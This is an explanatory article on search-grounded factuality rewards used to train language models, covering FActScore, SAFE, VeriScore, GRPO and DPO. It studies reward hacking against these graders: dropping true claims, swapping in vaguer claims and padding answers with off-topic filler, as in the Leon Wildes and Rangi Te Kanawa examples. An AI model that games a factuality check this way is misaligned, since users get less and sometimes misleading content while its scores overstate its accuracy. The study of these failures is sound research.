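# How language models learn to game factuality rewards that check claims by search

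## How does a search-grounded factuality reward work?

Language models write fluent answers that often contain false statements, known as hallucinations. A search-grounded factuality reward is one way to train against them. The model being trained, called the policy, answers a question. A program splits the answer into separate claims and looks up evidence for each with a search engine or another retrieval system. A model called the verifier then reads each claim beside the retrieved documents and gives a verdict. The program computes a score from the verdicts, and a learning algorithm changes the policy so that higher-scoring answers become more probable. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a numerical reward for its own outputs.

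Rewards for mathematics and programming are dependable and easy to compute, since a program can compare a final number or run the code. A four-paragraph biography has no such test. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, give this as their reason for building a reward out of automatic fact-checking, and add that a language model judging factuality unaided may hallucinate. The fact-checkers available to them were designed for comparing finished models, and errors in these tools matter more in training. A mistaken verdict in an evaluation distorts a score a little, but if a policy can reliably cause the same mistake, training will teach it to do so.

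### Scoring one answer by hand

A model given the prompt "Tell me a bio of Mary I of England" might reply, "Mary I became queen of England in 1553. Her parents were Henry VIII and Catherine of Aragon. She was born in 1515 and often lost money at cards."

A language model first extracts claims from the reply and rewords them so that each makes sense alone. For example, "she was born in 1515" becomes "Mary I of England was born in 1515". The system then forms a search query for each claim and retrieves documents, and the verifier compares the claim with the documents.

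| Claim | What the search returns | Supported? | Contradicted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary I became queen of England in 1553 | Biographies with this year | Yes | No |
| Mary I was a daughter of Henry VIII | Biographies that name him | Yes | No |
| Mary I's mother was Catherine of Aragon | Biographies that name her | Yes | No |
| Mary I was born in 1515 | Biographies that give 1516 | No | Yes |
| Mary I often lost money at cards | Biographies with no mention of cards | No | No |

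The last step is aggregation. If T is the number of extracted claims and S is the number the verifier judges to be supported, precision is P = S/T, here 3/5 or 0.6. The answer's detail level is S, here 3. The claim about cards is true (Mary's household accounts record her losses), but in this example it lowers precision as much as the wrong birth year does.

The score depends partly on how the extractor splits the reply into claims, which has nothing to do with the facts about Mary. If the extractor had put both parents into one claim, the same reply would have scored 2/4, or 0.5. Extraction can also vary between runs. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) ran one grader twice over the same responses and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them.

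### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

Most work on these rewards draws on three graders. All three follow the steps above, but they differ in what they count as a claim, where they search and who writes the query.

Search-grounded factuality rewards follow the pattern set by *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023). A language model breaks each sentence into atomic facts, which are short statements that each contain one piece of information. A ChatGPT biography contained about 35 of them. For each fact, a retriever selects five passages from the English Wikipedia page about the biography's subject, and a verifier judges whether the fact is true given those passages. The score is the average precision, or share of facts judged true, over all prompts that the model being tested answers, so a refusal doesn't lower it. When human annotators judged the facts, InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT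 58.3% and the search-based PerplexityAI 71.5%. ChatGPT had declined 14.2% of the prompts, which Min and colleagues presume helped its precision.

FActScore explicitly assumes that whether the source supports a fact is not open to debate, that every fact counts equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. It tests biographies against Wikipedia because that combination roughly meets these assumptions. A reward for general questions uses the same calculation, but the assumptions hold less well there.

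SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator that Jerry Wei and colleagues published in 2024, moved claim checking to the open web. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) report in *VERISCORE* that SAFE keeps FActScore's extraction prompt almost unchanged, then has a model replace pronouns and vague references in each claim, because a Google search, unlike a lookup on one known Wikipedia page, provides no context for identifying "he". A further pass checks whether each claim is relevant to the question. According to *PASS-FC* (2025), a later paper on fact-checking by search, a model then writes search queries for the relevant claims and searches iteratively before reaching a verdict. SAFE outputs the number of supported, irrelevant and not-supported facts. *HalluLens* (2025), a hallucination benchmark, lists SAFE's components as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Serper, an interface to Google Search.

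SAFE's relevance check is a weak safeguard against padding, since it removes relevant claims along with irrelevant ones. In a small test, Song and colleagues ran the extraction stage on five texts with 211 claims. It discarded 11% of the claims, and 58% of those were relevant.

Song and colleagues' own grader, VeriScore, drops both the rewriting and the relevance check. Its extractor reads the answer one sentence at a time, with neighbouring sentences as context, and takes out only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state with the details needed to identify it. Advice, opinion and fiction yield no claims. VeriScore then searches Google using each claim word for word as the query, so the policy's phrasing directly affects what the search finds. The verifier sees the title, snippet and link of up to ten results and never opens the pages. Opening them seems to add little. When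 the researchers read the full pages for 15 claims that the snippets had left unsettled, they could verify one more.

Precision takes no account of how much an answer contains. SAFE and VeriScore therefore report F1@K, which adds a recall term. K is the number of supported claims at which an answer gets full marks for recall:

R_K = min(S/K, 1)

F1@K = 2 · P · R_K / (P + R_K), or 0 if S = 0

This is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays low when either is low. For an answer with at most K supported claims, it simplifies to 2S/(T + K). Every claim adds one to the denominator, and a supported claim also adds two to the numerator. With K = 20, the value that Amatya and colleagues fix for biographies, the reply about Mary scores 6/25, or 0.24. With K = 26, which Song and colleagues use, it scores 0.19.

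Recall normally means the share of the relevant items that a search or an answer has found, which requires a list of those items. No such list exists here, so any K supported claims earn full recall. The choice of K also has a large effect on scores. *HalluLens* gives GPT-4 Turbo an F1@K of 95.0 at K = 64 and 66.4 at K = 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision in that comparison, 92.8, but an F1@64 of only 73.5. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims among the models under test, so a model's score depends on which other models are tested. Amatya and colleagues found that changing that pool moved F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical responses.

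### From a score to a change in behaviour

The usual algorithm for training on such a score is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt; Chen and colleagues sample four. The grader scores each one, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average from each reward:

A_i = r_i − (r_1 + … + r_N)/N

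The result, A_i, is the advantage of answer i. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more probable and those with below-average rewards less probable. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard version, which also divides by the group's standard deviation. Chen and colleagues omit this division, following a variant called Dr. GRPO. In both versions, four answers with the same reward produce no learning, however good or bad they are, because each reward is compared only with the group's average.

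Here is an invented group of four biographies of Mary I, once with precision as the reward and once with F1@20.

| Answer | Claims (T) | Supported (S) | Precision | Advantage | F1@20 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | −0.10 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| B | 10 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.47 | −0.03 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | +0.30 | 0.33 | −0.17 |
| D | 30 | 15 | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.60 | +0.10 |

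Under precision, training reinforces answer C, which has four safe claims, and most strongly discourages D, which contains the most supported information. Under F1@20, training discourages C most and reinforces A and D equally, even though the facts about Mary and the model's knowledge are the same in both columns. Over thousands of such groups, training moves the policy towards whatever the higher-scoring answers tend to have in common, which may be accuracy, brevity, length or a habit of phrasing.

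The reward is also a single number for the whole answer, so it doesn't indicate which claims lowered it. Every token (a word or a piece of one) receives the same advantage. Under F1@20, answer D's 15 unsupported claims therefore become more probable along with its 15 supported ones. This should partly average out over many samples, since answers with fewer errors tend to get higher rewards.

GRPO limits how far the policy moves in two ways. The first is clipping. GRPO multiplies each advantage by the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, and stops crediting changes once that ratio leaves a narrow band around 1. This keeps a single batch from shifting the policy too far. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. GRPO computes the divergence between the policy and a frozen reference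 model, usually the model from which training began, and subtracts β times that divergence from the training objective. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. *DeepSeekMath* keeps this penalty outside the reward so that it does not complicate the comparison within the group.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives the KL penalty a second use in factuality training. Low rewards make incorrect outputs less likely, while a suitable KL coefficient preserves correct answers that the starting model already gave. But the penalty applies to any departure from the reference model, whether or not it makes the output more accurate, so correcting a false belief can be penalized as much as learning to exploit the verifier. Raising or lowering the coefficient, β, strengthens or weakens the restraint on both.

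### Support, or merely no contradiction

The table for the first reply had two verdict columns because two rules are in use. FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore give credit only for claims that the documents support. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* instead checks whether the whole answer contradicts the retrieved documents, and gives a reward of one if the verifier finds no contradiction and zero otherwise. Mary's losses at cards therefore count against the answer under the support rule, but only the birth year counts against it under the contradiction rule.

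Human annotations by Song and colleagues suggest how often the rules disagree. Annotators compared 320 claims from model answers with Google results and found that the results supported 55% and contradicted 2.8%. The other 42% were inconclusive, nearly all because some part of the claim had no evidence either way. This group included the 2.2% of all claims that the results both supported and contradicted. A rule that accepts only supported claims would therefore accept 176 of the 320, while a rule that rejects only contradicted claims would accept 304, or 311 if it let the mixed cases pass. These proportions come from one retrieval set-up with short snippets and will differ for systems that retrieve other documents, but the inconclusive group is too large to treat as an edge case. VeriScore merges contradicted and inconclusive claims into one "unsupported" label because direct contradictions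 were so rare.

A support rule penalises true statements that the search did not confirm. A contradiction rule lets through fabrications that no retrieved document addresses, so a fabrication about an obscure subject is more likely to pass than one about a well-known subject. An audit by Amatya and colleagues is relevant to the first kind of error. In its sample of 300 claims, VeriScore's acceptances were much more reliable than its rejections. Two of the researchers labelled the claims without seeing VeriScore's labels. Where the two agreed with each other, they also agreed with VeriScore on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected.

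### What the verdicts leave out

Both rules measure truth only relative to the documents, which is why Min and colleagues define FActScore relative to a chosen source. They also tested how much the choice matters. Of 30 facts about little-known people that Wikipedia did not support, three had support elsewhere on the web. Two later results seem to conflict on how much the source matters. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced SAFE's Google search with a Wikipedia retriever and reports little effect, with counts of supported and not-supported facts that correlated with SAFE's at 0.93 and 0.82. Amatya and colleagues rechecked biography claims against the subject's Wikipedia article alone and saw precision fall by about twenty points for the methods that write long answers. Both results can be right, because a correlation can stay high while the level drops, and a single article is a narrower source than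 an encyclopedia. But the ranking of the methods also changed in the second test. That is harder to dismiss, since a group comparison in GRPO is a ranking.

The basic score also doesn't measure relevance. VeriScore credits a supported claim whether or not it helps answer the question, and it credits repetitions. The contradiction rule doesn't test for relevance either, since a correct paragraph about the wrong subject contradicts nothing. The basic score doesn't account for importance because every claim has the same weight, so the year of Mary's accession gets the same credit as the name of a minor courtier.

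Omissions are the hardest failures for the pipeline to detect because it starts from what the answer contains. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I that is almost entirely accurate. It reports her removal from the line of succession and her half-brother's accession, but never explains how she returned to the succession and became queen. No extracted claim covers that missing step, so no verdict can lower the score for it. Under F1@K, the omission lowers the score only if the answer has fewer than K supported claims, and facts about any other part of her life could fill the gap.

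### Gaming, and the evidence for it

Gaming, or reward hacking, means raising the reward while what it was meant to measure stays the same or gets worse. It does not require intent, because the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable whether the score comes from a shortcut or a real improvement. A short or cautious answer is not always gaming, since designers want a model to drop claims it is likely to get wrong. Gaming and real improvement are hard to tell apart when both raise the score.

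The following sections distinguish three grades of evidence for claims about gaming, which differ greatly in strength. The strongest comes from experiments in which researchers trained a policy on the reward and its answers changed in the way described. A weaker grade is a demonstrated flaw in the grader, such as SAFE's tendency to discard relevant claims. A policy could exploit such a flaw, but it is uncertain whether it would learn to do so in training. The weakest grade is a prediction from the incentives, such as the example of the four biographies above. Its arithmetic is correct for the invented numbers, but a real policy starts with its own tendencies, a KL penalty limits how far it can change, and the answers it samples may offer no such shortcut. In one run by Chen and colleagues with a precision term as the only reward, the number of supported claims per answer increased.

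### Who uses these graders

Researchers routinely use these methods to evaluate models. Min and colleagues graded 6,500 biographies from 12 models and from human writers, and Song and colleagues compared 16 models with VeriScore. The benchmark *FactBench* (2024) uses FActScore and SAFE as baselines. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of how to supervise AI systems, applies a modified SAFE to answers from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then uses the same model to combine the individual verdicts into an overall judgement.

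Use in training is rarer and came later. Some methods grade a batch of answers, then train on the results. FLAME, for example, ranks responses to factual prompts by precision, and *FactAlign* marks a response as desirable when its F1@100 under SAFE exceeds the model's own average. Chen and colleagues, most of them at Meta, put VeriScore inside the training loop, so that the grader scored new answers as the policy produced them. Speed had been an obstacle because the original program took about two minutes per response, but they cut this to under five seconds by running extraction, search and verification in parallel. Their full reward combines precision with terms for detail and relevance, because rewarding precision alone had encouraged gaming. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026), from Peking University and Microsoft Research Asia, uses VeriScore to label the reliability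 of reasoning steps for its own training method, as the reward for a reinforcement-learning baseline, and as the main metric in the final comparison.

These papers describe research runs on open models, including Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They do not show that any company has trained a commercial assistant with this kind of reward.

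## Why can a precision reward teach a model to make fewer claims?

An answer with one true claim and an answer with fifty true claims both have a precision of 1. Chen and colleagues point out that the one-claim answer is far easier for a model to write. A precision reward can therefore favour saying less, even though its formula doesn't include length.

### The value of one more claim

Suppose an answer has T claims, and S is the number that the verifier will support on average. The policy could add another claim, which has a probability p of gaining support. Expected precision then changes from S/T to (S + p)/(T + 1), which is an increase only if

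p > S/T

Adding a claim raises the expected score only if the claim is more likely to be supported than the average claim already in the answer. A claim with a 90% chance of being supported will, on average, lower the score of an answer whose precision is 95% and raise the score of one whose precision is 60%.

For example, a model might have five possible claims to make about a minor historical figure, with chances of being supported of 0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The table shows its expected score under three formulas if it keeps only the claim most likely to be supported, the two most likely, and so on.

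| Claims kept | Expected supported claims | S/T | S/(T + 1) | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.950 | 0.475 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 1.85 | 0.925 | 0.617 | 0.168 |
| 3 | 2.55 | 0.850 | 0.638 | 0.222 |
| 4 | 3.05 | 0.763 | 0.610 | 0.254 |
| 5 | 3.35 | 0.670 | 0.558 | 0.268 |

In the five-claim answer, expected plain precision is highest when the model keeps only the claim most likely to be supported. The average chance of support is 0.67, and dropping the claims at 0.5 and 0.3 raises it to 0.85. The claim at 0.7 is now below average, and once the model drops it, so is the claim at 0.9. The incentive to drop claims disappears only when the remaining claims are all equally likely to be supported, because dropping one then leaves the expected score unchanged.

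The middle formula is the precision term that Chen and colleagues use. They add 1 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when an answer contains no claims, but this also changes which answer scores best. An extra claim now raises the expected score if p > S/(T + 1), a lower threshold than before, and the best answer in the example keeps three claims. Amatya and colleagues observe that this term rises with the number of claims whenever precision stays the same. One true claim scores 0.5, for example, and fifty true claims score 0.98. The effect is smaller in long answers. With 24 supported claims out of 30, the threshold for another claim is 0.77 instead of 0.80, so the smoothed reward would shorten a long answer almost as much as plain precision does.

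F1@K has the same form, but with K in place of 1 and the result multiplied by two, as long as the answer has no more than K supported claims. With K = 20, the model does best by keeping all five claims, including one that is probably false. A sixth claim would raise the expected score even with a 14% chance of support. Given the same knowledge, the model does best with one, three and five claims under the three formulas, respectively.

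The example assumes that some of a model's claims are more reliable than others, and that the model adds less reliable ones as its answer gets longer. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4o, changing only the requested length. Across biographies of 183 people, precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at about 500. Precision fell less for descriptions of things other than people, from 98.1% to 96.9%.

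Zhao and colleagues also looked for the cause. When they put a false fact into the first sentence, the precision of the later sentences stayed at about 91%, so early errors hardly spread. The amount of preceding text made no difference. Precision fell more when the model kept writing about one topic than when it wrote about several, and they conclude that the model runs out of reliable facts and turns to less certain ones.

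Their figures also suggest that shortening a biography can remove a lot of accurate content for a small gain in precision. If the density of facts stays the same throughout, about 89.5% of the claims in the extra 400 words of the long biographies were supported. Cutting those words would raise precision by four percentage points but remove four-fifths of the content.

### Length bias in preference pairs

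The algebra shows which answer would score highest, but a model in training may never sample that answer. Early evidence of what happens in practice comes from offline training, which uses a fixed set of answers scored in advance.

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, sampled ten short biographies per person from Llama 1, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta. They scored each one by the share of its claims that Wikipedia supported. For every pair of biographies with different scores, they labelled the higher-scoring one as preferred. They then applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimizes this loss for each pair:

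L = −log σ(β · [log(π(y_c)/π_ref(y_c)) − log(π(y_r)/π_ref(y_r))])

Here y_c is the chosen answer, y_r is the rejected one, and π and π_ref are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to an answer. The logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the policy may move from the reference. The loss falls as the chosen answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one.

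DPO trains a model only on which of two whole answers is better. Chen and colleagues explain that this creates a length bias because the chosen answers, which lack the false statements, are shorter on average. The model can then learn to stop early, which is easier than learning to tell true claims from false ones. Training also tends to lower the probability of a true claim that appears only in the rejected answer, along with the errors around it.

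Chen and colleagues address this by pairing only answers of similar length. The lengths of the chosen and rejected answers, l_c and l_r, must satisfy |1 − l_c/l_r| ≤ 0.1, and the two precisions must differ by more than 0.1. From ten answers to each prompt, they take the qualifying pair with the largest difference in precision, and they discard the prompt if no pair qualifies. The resulting model averaged 25.7 supported claims per answer, compared with 23.5 for the original Llama 3.1 model and 17.5 for the supervised model from which DPO started. It didn't lose detail, but we can't tell from this comparison how much the length rule contributed. The rule also doesn't equalize the number of claims, so a long answer with a few safe claims can still be chosen over an equally long one that is full of facts.

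*Mask-DPO* (2025) has an annotating model label every sentence as correct or incorrect, then trains only on the correct sentences of the preferred answer and the incorrect sentences of the rejected one. DPO therefore no longer makes a true sentence less likely because it appeared in the rejected answer. But the method still chooses the preferred answer by its share of correct sentences.

Selecting training answers by precision may shorten a model's answers even without preference pairs. Before DPO or reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues trained their model to imitate the most precise of ten sampled answers to each prompt. Average precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, while the number of supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5. The same stage taught the model to write a long chain of reasoning before answering, so the selection rule may not be the only cause of the drop.

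### Telling filtering from omission

A model can raise its precision by dropping only false claims (filtering). It can also do so by dropping many true claims, as long as it drops a larger share of the false ones (omission). Counting supported and unsupported claims before and after training distinguishes the two. Filtering lowers the unsupported count and barely changes the supported count, while omission lowers both. Deleting claims at random would lower both by the same percentage.

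| Training run | Prompts | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues, pairs scored against Wikipedia | Biographies | 13.8 → 14.8 (+7%) | 12.2 → 3.8 (−69%) |
| Tian and colleagues, pairs scored by model confidence | Biographies | 13.8 → 10.6 (−23%) | 12.2 → 2.9 (−76%) |

Both runs in this table used the same starting model and the same people. The second scored claims by the model's own confidence instead of checking them against Wikipedia. It measured confidence by turning each claim into a question and checking how often 20 sampled answers agreed. The two runs had similar precision, 0.81 and 0.78, but the confidence-trained model lost almost a quarter of its correct facts. The Wikipedia-trained model made fewer claims but more correct ones, so it was mostly filtering out false ones. Human evaluators confirmed that its accuracy had improved, from 58%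 of facts to 85%.

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. For each factual prompt, they sampled four answers and paired the most precise with the least precise, leaving out pairs that differed too much in how well they followed the instruction. Training on these pairs alone reduced supported claims in biographies by 6%, from 21.1 to 19.8, and unsupported claims by 11%, from 26.8 to 23.9. The text became about 5% shorter. This is mild omission, only somewhat more selective than deleting claims at random.

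On two sets of fact-seeking questions, the same model filtered much better:

- On Alpaca Fact, supported claims rose from 16.7 to 17.5 and unsupported claims fell from 29.0 to 19.0.
- On FAVA, supported claims fell from 21.2 to 20.0 and unsupported claims from 25.8 to 15.9.

In both sets, the answers became more than 20% longer while the total number of claims fell by at least 20%, so word count is a poor guide to how many claims a model makes.

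A reward with a recall term should discourage a model from making fewer claims, and one later measurement is consistent with this. Amatya and colleagues compared FactAlign's released model, which was trained towards a high F1@100, with its starting model. The total number of claims fell only from 46.0 to 45.2, while supported claims rose by 6% and unsupported claims fell by 19%.

Evidence is less clear from online reinforcement learning, where the grader scores answers during training. Chen and colleagues report that optimizing for factuality alone taught their model to write much shorter answers. But the precision-only run in their ablation used the smoothed formula, and supported claims increased. Short answers have also appeared under the all-or-nothing contradiction reward when the KL penalty was weak. The collapse to a single safe claim is still only a prediction based on the reward's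 arithmetic.

### FAITH and the three-word biography

FAITH, a method that Dong and colleagues published in 2026, shortened responses the most in the comparison by Amatya and colleagues. It estimates whether a model knows the answer to a question, puts that estimate into the prompt, and rewards the model accordingly. The training questions have short reference answers, so the reward does not depend on a web search.

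In the reproduction, FAITH had the highest biography precision of the six models tested, at 0.374, but the difference from the untrained model's 0.351 was not statistically significant. Its answers averaged 0.4 supported claims, down from 12.0, and 0.2 unsupported claims, down from 15.6. Both counts fell by more than 95%, so the model was hardly more selective than random deletion would have been.

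Supervised training, not reinforcement learning, caused the collapse. The untrained model's biographies averaged 274 words. Supervised training on the short reference answers reduced this to 3 words, and reinforcement learning left it at 3. Someone comparing only the first and last models would have wrongly attributed the short biographies to the reward.

Amatya and colleagues trained a model with the reward of Chen and colleagues for about a tenth of the original number of steps. Supported claims in biographies fell from 12.0 to 10.1, but most of that drop came from the supervised stage, which alone had lowered them to 10.3.

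With answers this short, precision also depends heavily on how the grader scores an answer with no claims. Amatya and colleagues give such answers a zero, which puts FAITH at 0.101 on Alpaca Fact. Leaving them out raises its score to 0.781. The original FActScore penalizes answers with fewer than ten facts. Lin and colleagues removed that penalty from their evaluation because they expected a separate test of instruction following to catch answers with too little detail.

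### When saying less is right

A model should leave out some of what it might say. If a correct claim has a value of 1 and a false claim does c units of harm, including a claim is worthwhile when

p > c/(1 + c)

If a true claim does as much good as a false one does harm, the threshold for including a claim is a 0.5 probability that it is true. Leaving out a claim that is 90% likely to be true is justified only if a false claim does more than nine times as much harm as a true one does good. That may be reasonable for the dose of a drug, but it is harder to defend for an actor's early career. This threshold depends on the consequences of an error and stays the same whatever else the answer contains. Under plain precision, however, the model drops the 90% claim because it has a 95% claim available.

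Luo and colleagues label a step in the model's reasoning as reliable if the share of its claims with VeriScore support meets a fixed threshold. GPT-5 then rewrites the answer without relying on the unreliable steps. In a sample of 1,000 answers, this raised precision from 67.8% to 79.8%. Three Qwen3 models that learned to label and filter this way wrote answers 56% to 63% shorter, while their average F1@K rose. The researchers also switched some of the labels at random. Marking unreliable steps as reliable made the answers longer, and the opposite change made them shorter, so the cuts follow the model's estimate of reliability.

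The model may also have dropped true claims, even though its F1@K rose. With K = 20, an answer with 18 supported claims out of 40 scores 0.6, and so does an answer with 12 out of 20. The second answer has 14 fewer unsupported claims than the first, but also six fewer supported ones.

Counting supported and unsupported claims separately still has limits. The audit by Amatya and colleagues suggests that some of the claims VeriScore rejects are true. Average counts also don't show whether a model has kept the same claims. If it replaces a specific claim that has a 70% chance of being supported with a safer, less useful one that has a 95% chance, the expected supported count rises and the expected unsupported count falls, which looks like successful filtering.

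## How do vague and off-topic claims earn reward?

A model can raise its precision without shortening its answer by replacing specific statements with vaguer ones or by adding safe, off-topic statements. On average, both changes increase the number of supported claims, so a recall or detail term that discourages short answers also encourages both changes.

### Weaker statements are safer

If statement A implies statement B, then B is true whenever A is true, and so

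P(A) ≤ P(B)

A model can raise its expected reward by replacing a specific claim with a vaguer one that it implies. Suppose the model is 80% sure that a woman was born in Oslo, 60% sure that she was born in 1956 and 95% sure that she was born in Norway. If the city and year are independent, "She was born in Oslo in 1956" has a 48% chance of being true, while "She was born in Norway" has a 95% chance. An extractor that treats each statement as one claim gives them equal weight, so using the vaguer one nearly doubles the expected credit for that claim and leaves T unchanged. The expected values of S/T, S/(T + 1) and F1@K all rise.

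*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) uses the idea of possible worlds to describe vagueness as a partial form of abstention. A claim rules out some of the ways the world might be, a vaguer claim rules out fewer, and a refusal rules out none. The paper's method deliberately makes claims vaguer. It samples many answers to a question, groups them by meaning and builds nested sets around the most frequent answer. A language model then writes a claim that covers a whole set. If the samples for "When did Brexit happen?" are mostly 2020, with some for 2019 and 2016, the method adds 2019 first because it is closer to 2020, and the claim then has to cover 2019 and 2020. Under grading that did not penalize general answers, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way was more accurate than OpenAI's GPT-4o on a hard set of factual questions. The method improves accuracy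 by making claims less specific, without teaching the model new facts.

Being vague is reasonable when the model doesn't know the city, but a claim count also encourages vagueness about things the model knows fairly well. Suppose the model is 90% sure of Oslo and 97% sure of Norway, and a reader finds the country half as useful as the city. "Oslo" is then more useful to the reader (0.90 against 0.49 in expected value), but "Norway" has the higher expected count (0.97 against 0.90).

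Checking by search gives vague claims another advantage, because the verifier needs evidence for every part of a claim. Many of the inconclusive claims that Song and colleagues annotated could have been supported without the part that lacked evidence. Amatya and colleagues give the example of a biography in which VeriScore rejected the claim that Jessie Mae Brown Beavers was active in the civil rights movement in Mississippi but accepted that she "was an activist". A vaguer claim is always at least as likely to be true as a specific claim that implies it, but the verifier may still not find it supported. If a document mentions only Oslo, the verifier has to connect Oslo to Norway before it can accept "born in Norway".

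There is less evidence that policies learn to replace specific claims with vague ones. Chen and colleagues found more general statements in answers from a policy trained on precision and detail, and *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* reports high-level text from a Qwen3 model trained on VeriScore. Neither observation includes a measure of how specific the answers were before training. The starting model may also have little preference for specific wording. In *Can Language Models Be Specific?*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2022) asked models to fill the gap in sentences such as "Toronto is located in …" and found only a slight preference for answers like "Ontario" over "Canada". Those models are much older than the ones in the training experiments, so this is weak evidence about current policies.

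### Filler raises the average

A filler claim is a supported claim that doesn't help answer the question. The previous section's example had three fairly safe claims about a historical figure, of which 2.55 were expected to be supported. The next table adds filler claims that each have a 99% chance of being supported, such as textbook facts about the figure's profession.

| Filler claims added | Expected supported claims | S/T | S/(T + 1) | F1@20 |
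|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.55 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 7.50 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 12.45 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.75 |

All three scores rise even though the answer contains nothing new about the person. F1@20 rises most, because any supported claim counts towards its target of 20.

Filler raises the score even more when the model knows nothing about the subject. A plain admission of ignorance contains no claims and scores 0 under S/(T + 1). Adding ten filler claims raises the expected score to 9.9/11, or 0.90, which is higher than the 0.64 for the honest three-claim answer.

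Chen and colleagues designed their three-term reward to prevent this. For a correctly formatted answer it is

R = S/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + S) + μ · J

J is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the starting model, and 0 otherwise. In the main configuration, λ is 0 and μ is 0.1, so an answer can lose at most 0.1 for being off-topic. In the three-claim example, ten filler claims add 0.25 to the first term, more than offsetting that loss. In an answer with 24 supported claims out of 30, the same ten claims raise the first term only from 0.77 to 0.83, so losing the judge's preference would subtract more than the filler adds. By this arithmetic, the relevance term should deter filler better on subjects the model knows well than on obscure ones.

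### What the off-topic answers look like

Chen and colleagues saw this behaviour in their early experiments. When they asked a model "Who is Leon Wildes?", it replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was detailed and had high precision.

Amatya and colleagues collected similar biographies from FactGRPO, their reproduction of the method. The biographies come from a first training run that left out the relevance term. The score in the table is S/(T + 1).

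| Requested biography | What most of the answer is about | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Diego Suarez (garden designer) | Garden designers in general | 0.93 |
| Shaolin (humorist) | The Shaolin Temple in China | 0.84 |
| Alexandre Hohagen | The origins of his first name and surname | 0.75 |
| Kubota Beisen | Japanese art of the Edo and Meiji periods | 0.74 |
| Rangi Te Kanawa | The soprano Kiri Te Kanawa | 0.67 |

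In all five answers, the model admits to having little or no information about the person. In the first, it writes twice that it has no information about Suarez. Between these two statements, it explains that garden designers consider climate and soil, and it names Gertrude Jekyll, Russell Page and Piet Oudolf. A score of 0.93 requires at least 13 claims, nearly all of them supported. The extractor increases the number of claims by splitting general sentences, for example into one claim that garden designers consider the climate and another that they consider the soil type.

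The Suarez biography probably wouldn't mislead a reader, since it states which information is missing. The Te Kanawa answer is riskier because a careless reader could mistake one singer's career for the other's.

### Did the reward produce the filler?

To measure how common filler is, Amatya and colleagues had a language model label each claim as relevant or irrelevant to the prompt. For each method that writes long answers, 36% to 46% of the biographies (178 to 223 of 490) contained at least one filler claim. FAITH, whose biographies are about three words long, had one such biography. Biographies with more filler claims also received a higher FactGRPO reward on average.

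These figures show that filler is common and goes with higher reward, but they don't show that the reward caused it. The correlation comes from pooling biographies of different people, whereas GRPO compares answers to the same prompt. Also, 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contain filler, which is at the bottom of the range. If its reward were a strong cause of filler, we would expect that share to be near the top.

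A better test compares the trained models with the untrained one. The next table shows the results after Amatya and colleagues removed irrelevant claims from the score. It includes KnowRL, a method designed for short questions with known answers.

| Model | Biographies: supported claims | Precision lost (points) | Alpaca Fact: supported claims | Precision lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Llama 3.1 | 12.0 → 10.6 | 6.8 | 19.9 → 15.9 | 12.7 |
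| FLAME | 10.6 → 9.7 | 4.4 | 18.2 → 14.5 | 12.1 |
| FactAlign | 11.7 → 10.4 | 5.9 | 18.1 → 14.4 | 11.4 |
| KnowRL | 11.3 → 10.0 | 4.4 | 20.8 → 16.9 | 11.1 |
| FactGRPO | 10.1 → 9.0 | 4.1 | 17.6 → 13.2 | 15.3 |

Precision fell by 4 to 15 points across the trained models, but the untrained model also produced irrelevant claims. They made up about 12% of the supported claims in its biographies, compared with 11% for FactGRPO, and it lost more precision on biographies than any of the trained models. The model probably already offered general information in place of a biography before training.

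On Alpaca Fact, by contrast, a quarter of FactGRPO's supported claims were irrelevant, compared with a fifth of the untrained model's. The increase could reflect a reward that encourages filler. But Amatya and colleagues trained each method only once, and FactGRPO's supervised stage may account for some or all of the difference.

The language model's labels are also less reliable for the claims it removed. Where two human annotators agreed with each other, they confirmed the model's label for 99% of the claims it had kept as relevant but only 55% of those it had removed. The true drops in precision are therefore smaller than the table shows. Even the 55% may be too high, because the annotators were told to choose "irrelevant" when unsure. Their definition of "irrelevant" also included facts mainly about a related person or place, which many readers would accept as useful context.

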